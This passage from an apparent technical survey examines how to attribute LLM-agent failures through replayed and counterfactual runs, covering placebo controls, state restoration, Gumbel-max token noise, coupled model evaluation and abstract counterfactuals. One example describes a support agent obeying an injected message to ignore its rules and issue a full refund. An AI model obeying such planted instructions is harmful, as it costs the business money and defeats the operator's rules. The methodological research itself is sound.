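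These are interventional probabilities from a restored state. They differ from the 0.6 computed earlier for Tuesday's run because the re-run randomizes the conditions in aisle two again instead of keeping the pallet where it was. Holding the sampling noise in a model's text fixed in the same way requires other methods.

When the change is to the whole policy, the control is the unchanged agent continuing from the same point. Estimating the effect on a single failure takes a fair number of continuations, whether the change is to one step or the whole policy. If the change raises the success rate from 30% to 60%, five continuations with the change and five without give a 95% interval of about ±59 percentage points around the difference. Forty of each give about ±21 points. Fewer continuations per failure can be enough to estimate the average effect over many failures.

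### When one success counts as proof

Suppose an agent recovers by chance in 30% of restarts. The probability that at least one of five restarts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A rule that flags a step as the cause of a failure whenever at least one of five attempts succeeds will flag 83% of the steps that had nothing to do with the failure.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose three replacements for each step of a failed run. A step scores 1, marking it as a cause of the failure, if any replacement leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The method has no placebo to control for runs that recover by chance. If each attempt has a 30% chance of recovery, a step that did not cause the failure still scores 1 with probability 0.66. In a run with ten such steps, six or seven would score 1 on average.

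Data from Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that many steps pass this test. In a side experiment on school maths problems, with five proposals per step, 615 of 825 steps had at least two successful replacements. That averages about six steps per run across the 100 failed runs, although they report that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps. Some of the successes could be real, since a later step can correct an earlier mistake. A placebo would have shown how many were due to chance.

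Many of the outcomes were also predictions, because the system re-ran the agent's work only on a Python programming benchmark. For the maths problems and two web-search benchmarks, a language model judged whether the altered run would have succeeded. The prompt that requested replacements contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer made almost no difference on the maths problems, but it lowered the success rate of the proposed replacements by 21 points on one web-search benchmark.

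CausalFlow has one safeguard, a consensus check in which two further model-based critics review each blamed step:

consensus = (score + first critic's agreement × confidence + second critic's agreement × confidence) ÷ 3

Agreement is 1, 0.5 or 0, and a step passes if the consensus is at least 0.5. A blamed step already scores 1, so it passes if one critic agrees with confidence 0.5, even if the other disagrees completely. The critics review the transcript without re-running the agent, so they cannot measure how often it recovers by chance. Bonagiri and colleagues applied the check only to the maths problems, where it kept 65% of the blamed steps.

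They also report a "precision" of 0.68 to 0.84 for the blamed steps. But they count a step as correctly blamed if some replacement makes the run succeed, which is the same rule they used to blame it, so this measure can't detect wrongly blamed steps.

### How diagnoses from transcripts fare

In most work on agent failures, a person or a model reads the transcript and names the decisive step. Canale and Soulis tested such diagnoses by acting on them. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents look up orders, issue refunds, send emails and correct stock levels. A program checks the final state against the right answer, and refunds must match to the cent.

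The experiment used 62 failed runs by three small models, averaging 66 steps. Each of 13 models, including two of the three that had produced the failures, received the full transcripts and the information that the runs had failed, then chose one step in each run and a replacement action for it. The system repeated the recorded actions up to that step and checked that every observation matched the recording byte for byte. The original agent then continued the run five times after the replacement action and five times after its own original action.

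The best diagnoser, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points over the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32 points, but reached 47 with more reasoning. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a diagnosis from a transcript, the agent succeeded in 35 to 56% of continuations, depending on the diagnoser, before the placebo's success rate was subtracted. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

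One failed run shows why the choice of step matters. The agent had issued the correct refunds but sent an incomplete email.

| Proposed change | Success with the change | Success with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

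The change at step 42 replaced a correct refund with a wrong one. Yet replaying the original refund led to success in three of five runs, because the agent then wrote a new email. Counting one success as proof would have wrongly identified step 42 as the cause of the failure, since restarting the agent was enough to produce a success.

Canale and Soulis also replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps. The agent succeeded 28% of the time, and subtracting the placebo reduced this to about zero. They describe 28% as the amount the placebo removes from every score. This is too high, since it removed between 2 and 12 points for the models that gave a valid answer on every failure. How often the agent recovers by chance depends on where it restarts, so the placebo has to restart at the same step as the change.

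Canale and Soulis's choice of failures also kept chance recovery low. They included a failure only if the agent failed the task at least twice in three fresh attempts and recovered at most once in five replays from its first irreversible action. When they tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced three repeated failures, and the agent recovered from those in 60, 80 and 80% of replays. When an agent recovers this often, almost any proposed fix would look successful without a placebo.

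A model's agreement with the others about the decisive step was a poor guide to whether its repairs worked. GPT-6 Astra had the highest agreement, choosing the other models' most common answer in 87% of cases, but ranked eighth on repairs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend comparing attribution scores with a baseline that uses only a step's position. Canale and Soulis cite them as finding that always naming the last step is right 67 to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell from 45 points to 28.

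A successful repair doesn't identify the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, an operator can fix the outcome either by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by correcting the refund at step 40. Explaining why the agent failed requires further evidence.

A second test measured whether models could prevent failures rather than explain them afterward. The models watched runs as they unfolded and could replace one irreversible action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 31 points on the 62 failures, compared with 45 when it read the finished transcripts. The other three models that did both tests showed no significant difference between their two scores.

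### Repairs on web tasks

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures by teams of language-model agents on web tasks. Three complete reruns without guidance fixed 6.9% of the failures. If all the failures were equally likely to be fixed, that would be about 2.4% per attempt, so a rule that requires only one success in five attempts would wrongly identify a harmless step as the cause 11% of the time, not 83%. This error rate depends on the recovery rate without guidance, which an investigator has to measure.

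Their own method restarts the agents at a step with visible signs of trouble and adds an instruction about the problem. One attempt fixed 20% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step and 1.3% at the last step. This is good evidence that the combination works, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the chosen step from that of the instruction, and it has no placebo at that step.

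Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. Even when a rerun gives the accepted answer, the agents may not have overcome the original problem. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because they couldn't find the data. In a rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns.

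### The point of commitment

We can also resample the agent's decision at each step, instead of testing a proposed fix, and see where the outcome changes. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund causes the harm, but the agent decided to do it one step earlier.

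The difficulty is that a re-run from an early step also gives the agent a new chance at every later step. The same thing happens if we re-run Tuesday's round from the start of each aisle, always at high speed:

| Re-run from the start of | Chance that the run still has a bump | Reduction from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle one | 0.271 | 0.729 |
| Aisle two | 0.190 | 0.810 |
| Aisle three | 1 | 0 |

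Aisle one seems almost as responsible as aisle two, although the robot crossed it cleanly. The reduction comes from crossing aisle two again.

Shah's rule defines the point of commitment as the latest step at which a re-run still changes the outcome, judged by whether the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. In this example, that step is aisle two, after which a re-run no longer prevents the failure.

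The rule selects the last step at which the agent could still avoid the failure, which may be later than the step where the trouble began. If an agent misreads a policy at step 5 but sometimes notices the error at step 40, the rule can select step 40. With enough continuations, even a small chance of recovery at a late step will produce an interval that excludes zero.

A placebo separates the effects of the steps more directly. It replays the original action at one step and then continues afresh, which is the same as re-running from the next step. For aisle two, the bump risk is 1 with the placebo and 0.190 with the re-run, a reduction of 0.810. For aisle one, the risk is 0.190 with the placebo and 0.271 with the re-run, so re-running that clean crossing raises the risk.

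Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step in such a failed run goes wrong with probability 0.3 when we draw it again. Drawing both again lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. A re-run from the first step draws both again, so it has this whole effect. A re-run from the second step keeps the first mistake, so it lowers the probability of failure only to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect of 0.91.

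Shah divides the total with Shapley values, which average what each step contributes over every order in which the steps could be held at their recorded actions. Holding one step raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, and holding the other as well raises it to 1. Each step's share is therefore

(0.21 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.455

The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested both methods only on small artificial models with known answers, so the results check the calculations but don't show how well the methods work on real agents. Tools with real side effects are outside the program's scope.

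### Changing the model, prompt or tools

Gonuguntla switched between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B partway through software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. For each run, the experiment replayed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment up to 30% or 70% of the run's length, then continued once with the other model and once with the original as a control. The replayed commands' return codes exactly matched the recorded ones in 707 of 708 cases.

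After an early switch, the first action differed from the recorded one in 74% of runs when the larger model took over and 77% when the smaller one did. In the controls, it differed in 35% and 6% of runs, respectively. Without controls, an observer would have attributed this ordinary variation to the new model.

There is much less evidence about success. The swaps changed the outcome five times, on three tasks, and none of the 359 controls did. But the original runs solved at most 3% of the tasks, and one continuation per condition is not enough to estimate a success rate for any single case. The models also used different number formats, so the swaps compare complete setups rather than model sizes alone. Predictions made by joining separate logs of the two models were wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success.

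When we switch models partway through a run, the new model inherits the old model's files and conversation, including any mistakes. The result shows only how the new model continues from that point. To learn how it would have handled the whole task, we have to restart from the beginning.

Prompt changes need the same control. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) creates labelled failures by restarting an agent at a random step with an instruction to make a certain kind of error. It labels that step "decisive" if the run fails. The label is wrong whenever the agent would have failed without the instruction, and measuring how often that happens requires restarts with the original prompt.

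*AgentRewind* (2026) tests whether agents benefit from being able to undo their work. It starts two versions of an agent from copies of the same failed state and gives both the same record of the failure, but only one can return to an earlier point. Starting from the same state removes differences in how the two versions reached it.

### Checking the restoration

A restored state can look right and still behave differently. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. They required the printed outputs, the database changes and the final verdict to match. With the ordinary settings, 42 runs passed, compared with 68 when they reset the random-number generator before every interaction. Most of the extra failures under the ordinary settings involved differences in login-token text.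 When they ignored printed text, 66 runs passed with the ordinary settings and 70 with the resets.

Ignoring the text isn't always safe, because a live agent might react to it. Hidden differences can matter too. In one run, both restorations passed every check, but one had produced 20 different login tokens and the other had produced the same token repeatedly. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the current token and tried to change a playlist with the first token. The app allowed the change in the restoration with 20 tokens but refused it in the other, where logging out had cancelled the only token.

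Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a related problem in a test environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each, using a fixed script in place of a language model. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

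Pakhomov and Nijkamp had to compare the restored copies with the original run to detect this error. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed it. Nor would comparing final results, which were the same every time because the script retried failed tools.

In November 2026 they proposed a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history:

- Restore a state that can actually run, including the environment and the running program's random numbers and open connections.
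- Change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and continue the same agent.
- Report a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between the restored state and the original run, with the required level fixed in advance.
- Include a control with the history unedited.

The test that a restored state must pass depends on the claim it is used to support. For a claim about one exact path, the restored and original states must produce identical continuations under the same randomness. If the claim is only about success rates, it is enough that repeated continuations from each state succeed at similar rates. Someone who can't run the test for every failure may use an estimation method that has passed such tests on a representative sample.

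We can edit an agent's history by correcting its errors, attributing the same text to a different source, replacing the text with harmless text of equal length, or inserting an error. After an edit, the history may no longer match the state of the world. If an agent issued a wrong refund, for example, correcting the transcript doesn't correct the shop's records. To measure the error's full effect, we have to restart the run from before the refund or change both the history and the records.

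The standard is sensible but demanding, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet run the full experiment they designed around it. They had two language-model coders assess summaries of 41 papers on agent failures, looking for papers that restored a runnable state and continued the same agent. One coder found one such paper and the other found three. ReplayRCA meets much of the standard, which is easier in its simulated shop because the shop's entire state is a simple data structure.

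### Websites and people

We can't restore a live website to an earlier state or make a customer forget an email. A partial solution is to restore only what the agent saw. Luan and colleagues restart the agents and feed them the recorded model outputs and tool results until the chosen step, then reconnect them to the live web. This reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for complete reruns. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed one because of too many requests. Doing a control run at about the same time helps, because changes to the site then affect both runs.

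*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets the tester choose which parts of a run are replayed from the record and which are executed live with new code. For example, a tester can replay a model's recorded request for a dangerous action and check that a new safeguard blocks it. On six recorded incidents, these tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Recorded answers become unreliable once the agent's queries differ from the recorded ones, so this method is better for testing a safeguard than for testing a new policy's whole course of action.

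Another option is to test whether the suspected weakness recurs on new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) builds tasks with automatic checks and known solutions, then observes whether the agent makes the same error. If it does, that is evidence that the weakness is general, but it doesn't show that the error caused the original failure.

Simulated people can replace real ones, with some loss of realism. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, reports that language models playing users tend to be too cooperative and too uniform, which makes agents look more capable than they are. A policy that depends on patient customers could therefore outperform the other policy in simulation but do worse than it with real customers.

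To decide which policy to use in future cases, the operator can run a randomized trial without restoring anything. The operator assigns each new customer at random to the nominal or the intervention policy and compares the outcome rates. If a live trial is too risky, the operator can run the new policy alongside the old one without carrying out the new policy's actions. This shows where the two policies would act differently, but not how the customer would have responded to the new policy's actions.

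## Holding the randomness of generated text fixed

When we re-run a language-model agent with a changed prompt, the new text differs from the recorded text partly because of the prompt and partly because of fresh randomness. Averaging over many continuations removes the randomness, but it doesn't show how the changed prompt would have altered the one text we recorded. We can often find this out by reusing the randomness from the recorded run, because it comes from a program that can repeat it.

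### Writing the sampler as a Gumbel-max model

For each new token, a language model's neural network deterministically computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A separate routine, the sampler, then uses these probabilities to draw one token at random and adds it to the text.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) independently write a language model's sampler as a Gumbel-max model. Tokens take the place of an MDP's next states, and each token's score at a given position in the text is its log-probability plus noise. We can then change the probabilities, by changing the prompt or the model's weights, while keeping the noise fixed.

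Suppose a language model now controls the aisle robot by writing "fast", "slow" or "wait" before each aisle, and somebody adds "drive carefully" to its prompt. Here are two sets of noise values that both give "fast" under the original prompt:

| | fast | slow | wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, original prompt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability, careful prompt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First set of noise values | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
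| Score, original prompt | **0.79** | −0.90 | −1.80 |
| Score, careful prompt | **0.10** | −0.39 | −1.11 |
| Second set of noise values | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Score, original prompt | **−0.31** | −0.60 | −2.70 |
| Score, careful prompt | −1.00 | **−0.09** | −2.01 |

With the first set, the model would still have written "fast" under the careful prompt, but with the second it would have written "slow". If we know only that the model wrote "fast", we average over all the noise that could have produced it. The careful prompt would then have given "fast" with probability 0.50, "slow" with 0.34 and "wait" with 0.16. In a fresh run with that prompt, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so taking into account the word the model actually wrote makes that word more likely.

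### Regenerating a recorded text

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random-number generator at each position as the model generates text, then recompute the noise from that state when they need it. Storing the noise itself would take a lot of memory, because there is a value for every token in the vocabulary at every position. If we regenerate only the end of a text, we can't restart from the original seed, because its first draws were used for the beginning.

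In their main example, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it repeated the next sentence word for word before diverging. The new name alone changed the model's probabilities enough to alter the ending from Lyra losing everything for gold to Maeve wishing for her lost love and getting him back.

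A difference like this grows quickly because each new word changes the probabilities of all later ones. The noise is also tied to word positions, so if the new text gains one extra word, every later word gets the noise that belonged to its neighbour, and the text loses much of its resemblance to the original. Even so, in 4,000 regenerated replies to users' questions, replies were on average closer to the original when generated with the original noise than with fresh noise.

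Ravfogel and colleagues start from text that was generated without saving the noise. They infer noise that could have produced each recorded token, as is done for recorded transitions in an MDP, and sample fresh noise for positions past the end of the text. This lets them ask what a given sentence would have been if the model's weights were different. With the weights unchanged, the inferred noise reproduces the sentence exactly, so any difference comes from the change in weights.

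They used this method to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit changed the weights of GPT2-XL to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand. When a text began with the first five words of a random Wikipedia sentence, unrelated to either edit, the regenerated version differed from the original by 10 to 15%. Other ways of changing a model altered more of the text. These percentages measure how much text changed, not how much harm the edit did, because one altered word can change everything after it. For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the regenerated versions placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other facts changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date went from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a Pope Hadrian.

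Chatzi and colleagues also looked for bias by having Llama 3 8B invent 114 people for a census, changing each person's sex, and regenerating the attributes that followed. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen had they been men. The median incomes of the invented men and women were identical, so comparing medians would have missed this. Many fresh re-runs with the sex changed could also have revealed the average effect, but not which of these records the change altered.

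### Is the sampler part of the model?

Other samplers give the same probabilities but different counterparts. If a sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments for "fast", "slow" and "wait", in that order, each as long as the word's probability, and picks the word whose segment contains a uniform random number, then a recorded "fast" becomes "slow" under the careful prompt half the time and never becomes "wait". Ravfogel and colleagues point to a theorem that narrows the choice, but only among samplers that add independent noise from a single distribution to each log-probability and take the largest sum. Of these, only samplers with Gumbel noise give the right probabilities for three or more tokens.

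For text, someone can read the sampler's code. If the sampler draws tokens by the Gumbel-max method and saves its noise, the program and the saved noise determine what it would have written under another prompt. We have no such access to the mechanism behind a bump in aisle two. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, though, and Chatzi and colleagues note that counterfactual stability is then no longer guaranteed.

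Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that none of this machinery is necessary. On this view, a language model is a set of probabilities, the sampler is an implementation detail, and the draw is best treated as truly random. A recorded text then gives no information about what other prompts would have produced, so we can answer the counterfactual question by running the new prompt. This works on commercial models whose samplers outsiders cannot inspect. Beckers regards shared Gumbel noise as an added bias towards texts close to the recorded one, which is useful for some purposes but unhelpful when we want to find a small prompt change that makes the output very different. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a later paper on generating student writing, similarly treats recovered noise as an adjustable control over similarity to a reference text.

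Beckers is right that the probabilities alone don't settle the matter. Oddly, though, the proposed rule gives the recorded text with certainty if the prompt is unchanged, but makes the record irrelevant if a single comma is added to the prompt. Anyone who wants to know what a small change did to a particular text has to keep the rest of the random draw fixed and say which sampler they assumed.

### Comparing two models on the same noise

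Shared noise can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare two models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) first consider two identical copies of one model. If the copies are sampled independently, they will sometimes disagree about a question, and it takes many samples to establish that they are equally good. With shared noise, they always agree. The paper calls this coupled generation. Using the same seed for both models is enough to couple them when they answer the same prompt from the beginning.

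Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and one model answers it correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.7. With independent noise, the difference in their scores has variance 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the other is, so the difference is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and its variance is 0.09. The expected difference is 0.1 in both cases, but sharing the noise requires only a fifth as many samples to estimate it with the same precision.

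Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the two scores are positively correlated on shared noise, so that coupling saves samples, in two cases:

- Both models always give one of two single-token answers, and the sampler satisfies counterfactual stability.
- Both models give single-token answers from the whole vocabulary, the sampler is Gumbel-max, and the models' probabilities are close enough.

Their formula for the saving is equivalent to the earlier variance rule for coupled runs, and it is correct for a single question. For a set of questions, the covariance has to be measured within each question and then averaged across questions. Two models that both fail the hard questions have correlated scores whether or not they share noise, so that correlation is not a benefit of coupling.

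In the experiments, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions in college computer science. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between their scores with an error of about 0.034. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case, because when an answer is a single token, we can read its probability directly from the model without sampling. The method is more useful for long answers, and the paper reports similar results on school maths problems and programming tasks. It also requires access to the models' probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so it suits a developer comparing versions of one model better than a customer comparing two companies' products.

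### Why coupled and independent rankings can differ

Many evaluations show a judge two models' replies to the same prompt and record which one wins. Coupling can change the resulting win rates even with unlimited samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, each with one good and one bad reply:

| | Good reply, prompt 1 | Good reply, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
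|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| Model B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Independent sampling ranks the models C, B, A, and coupled sampling ranks them A, C, B. Suppose two models give the good reply with probabilities p and q, where q is larger. With independent noise, the better model wins with probability q(1 − p) and loses with probability p(1 − q). With shared noise, it wins with probability q − p and never loses. The difference between the win and loss probabilities is q − p in both cases, but independent noise adds p(1 − q) to each of them. This addition is largest when both models are near 50%, so Prompt 1 has more weight in the independent win rates than in the coupled ones.

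The independent win rate correctly measures how often a user who sees one reply from each model would prefer the first, so the paper seems to go too far in suggesting that a model's lead in ordinary evaluations may not be genuine because the randomness confounds it. The coupled win rate measures a counterfactual: how often replacing one model with the other would have improved a reply, given the same draw. It depends on the sampler, so two laboratories with different samplers could get different coupled rankings of the same models. An operator who wants to know which model will give more good replies needs neither win rate, because the average column shows this directly. In this example, counting a tie as half a win also gives the order A, C, B under both methods, but that remedy isn't guaranteed to work with more than two grades of reply.

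The effect was small. The same team compared six Llama models on 500 user questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Under independent sampling, the full 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. Under coupling, the full model came first with 0.367, against 0.356 for the compressed version, and no two models swapped places.

### When the text sets something in motion

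An agent's words have consequences that involve chance of their own. Suppose that on Tuesday the language model wrote "fast" before aisle two and the robot bumped the pallet. We want to know whether the robot would have avoided a bump there if the prompt had said to drive carefully. If "wait" keeps the robot out of the aisle and the original bump equation holds, the answer depends on which noise we keep:

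| Kept from Tuesday | Chance of no bump in aisle two |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 |
| The aisle | 0.50 |
| The aisle and the token noise | 0.36 |

Holding the aisle fixed matters most here, because most of the 0.95 comes from cases where the aisle doesn't have that pallet. Holding the token noise fixed as well lowers the figure further, because a model that wrote "fast" on that draw is more likely than usual to write it again with the same noise.

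Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, built a system that keeps both kinds of noise. An operator asks for a mobile-network configuration in plain words, a language model turns the request into settings, the network runs, and the model writes a report. To estimate what a different request would have led to, the system reuses the saved token noise. It uses a neural network, trained on a simplified simulator, to infer the mobile network's noise from the recorded measurements. It then runs the new settings through that simulator with the inferred noise.

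Farzaneh and colleagues could test the method because they used a full network emulator in place of the real system and could re-run it on the same seed to get the true counterfactual outcome. On 100 test requests, the method's average error in predicted data rates was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the emulator. A judge model chose the method's report as the closest to the true counterfactual one in 92 cases. The requests changed only a few settings, such as the number of users, and the simplified simulator was built with the same software as the emulator. On a real network, the inferred noise could easily be less accurate.

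The system can also produce several reports, with a guarantee that, at a chosen rate, at least one is acceptable. Setting this guarantee requires examples with known true counterfactuals, which again only an emulator can supply.

### The same token with a different meaning

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that token noise is often the wrong thing to hold fixed. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). It chooses 2. We then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and the other two options are cautious. Holding the token noise fixed makes the agent more likely to choose 2, and so to face the lion, even though its original choice was cautious.

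Free text has a similar problem. One intervention steered a model's biographies from men to women. When a recorded biography of a journalist was regenerated under this intervention with the same token noise, the new version described somebody with a law degree.

Their alternative, abstract counterfactuals, puts a category between the situation and the action, such as "cautious" or "reckless":

1. Classify the recorded action, and infer what noise could have led to that category in the recorded situation.
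2. Keep that noise, substitute the new situation's probabilities for the categories, and work out which category results.
3. Choose an action from those the agent would ordinarily take in the new situation, restricted to that category.

Suppose the agent gives the three options probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 with the bear, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 with the lion. It is then cautious with probability 0.7 with the bear and 0.5 with the lion. Under a stable model, given that it was cautious with the bear, the probability that it is also cautious with the lion is 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71. The third step divides this probability between options 1 and 3 in their usual ratio of two to three.

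| Option with the lion | Fresh run | Token noise kept | Category noise kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cautious) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 (face the lion) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 3 (cautious) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

This works only if the noise acts on the choice of category as a whole. The paper's equations instead apply the noise to the step that classifies an action already chosen. Here the action fully determines the category, so that noise has no effect and the equations give the probabilities for a fresh run.

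Pona and colleagues prove that their answers average back to the interventional distribution. If we average over all the noise, each category has its ordinary probability in the new situation. The third step multiplies this by the ordinary probability of the action within the category, and adding up over categories gives

sum over categories of P(category) × P(action given category) = P(action)

We can check this for option 2. The agent is cautious with the bear 70% of the time, and in those cases it would face the lion with probability 0.286. In the other 30% of cases, it faces the bear and would certainly face the lion too. The overall probability of facing the lion is 0.7 × 0.286 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, the same as in a fresh run. Token-level counterfactuals also pass this test, so the test doesn't show which method is right about a single run.

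### Results on games, biographies and comments

The first trial used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of choose-your-own-adventure games with labels for harmful or deceptive behaviour. The paper shows only a few scenes. In one, the agent had chosen an option labelled as physical harm. The abstract method raised the probability of harmful options in the new scene, while the token method raised the probability of whichever option had the same number as the original choice. Some new scenes had more options than the old ones, and in those scenes the missing token noise was set to zero. Drawing fresh noise would have been fairer to the token method.

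The other two trials measured how often the most probable category in the regenerated texts differed from the recorded one. The trial on biographies applied the steering from men to women to GPT2-XL and used the person's profession as the category. The trial on Reddit comments changed the last token of the prompt and used an emotion as the category.

| Test | Category changed, abstract method | Category changed, token noise |
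|---|---|---|
| Biographies, known professions | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, discovered topics | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, known emotions, GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, known emotions, Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% |
| Comments, discovered topics, GPT2-XL | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, discovered topics, Llama 3.2 1B | 41% | 67% |

For the "discovered" categories, GPT-4o mini read samples from both situations and proposed the groups itself.

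These results show that the method keeps the category, as it was designed to. They don't show that the answers are true, because nobody knows the right counterpart of a biography, and a program that copied the recorded category would score 0%. The measure also uses only the most probable category, so a drop in its probability from 0.95 to 0.55 could count as no change. Somebody checking an edited model for side effects, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, might want to see changes of category, such as a journalist becoming a lawyer.

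### Choosing the abstraction

The result depends heavily on the categories, which the person asking the question chooses. If everything falls into a single category, the record provides no information and the method reduces to a fresh run. If each option number has its own category, the method reduces to the token method. If every distinct free-text reply is its own category, the recorded reply will hardly ever be likely in the new situation, so the answer is again close to that of a fresh run.

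Even sensible categories leave out some distinctions. "Cautious" covers both hiding and running, so an agent that hid from the bear is no more likely to hide from the lion than one that ran. Someone investigating whether the agent tends to abandon its companions would need to separate the two, and would get different probabilities from the same recorded run. Pona and colleagues leave the decision about how broad the categories should be to expert judgement or to the program that discovers them. The classifier also introduces errors. The one for emotions had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels, of only 0.63, compared with 0.85 for professions.

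The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available, though it needs many samples for each answer. It seems wise to fix the categories before looking at any regenerated text, and to repeat the calculation with at least one other reasonable set of categories. If hiding and running lead to different conclusions about the agent, the single category "cautious" was too coarse for the question.

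## When the agent or those around it respond to the change

The slow aisle robot has a 0.885 chance of a clean run if people in the warehouse treat it as they treated the fast one. Suppose they learn over a few weeks that the robot is slow and start stepping out in front of it, so that its risk in each aisle rises from 0.04 to 0.11. Its chance of a clean run is then 0.89³ ≈ 0.705, below the 0.729 of the fast robot it replaced. The effect of the change falls from 0.156 to −0.024.

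People's habits depend on how the robot usually drives, so the robot slowing down once does not change them.

This makes the problem easy to miss in a trial. A one-week trial could end before anybody notices the change, and it would give 0.885. A year-long trial of one slow robot among ten would give the same figure if people met that robot too rarely to adjust. Random assignment removes hidden confounding but not this problem, because people respond to how many of the robots are slow, and a small trial keeps that number low. The manager can work out in advance how large a response would cancel the benefit. Slow driving stops being safer when its risk reaches 0.10, so the manager has to judge whether new habits could plausibly raise the risk by 0.06.

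### Before or after the others choose

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of intervention in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A pre-policy intervention comes before the other agents choose their policies, so they can take it into account. A post-policy intervention comes after they have chosen, so they carry on as before. The two differ in what the other agents know when they choose, not in the order of moves. For a pre-policy intervention, we change the game and then work out what everyone would do, whereas for a post-policy one we first work out what everyone would do in the original game. The aisle robot's 0.885 is the post-policy answer and 0.705 is the pre-policy one.

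Their main example is a worker who may go to university before applying for a job. Half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. The firm's hiring system has data on whether the worker went to university, but not on the worker's type. The published results are consistent with a worker gaining 5 from getting the job and losing 1 from going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy.

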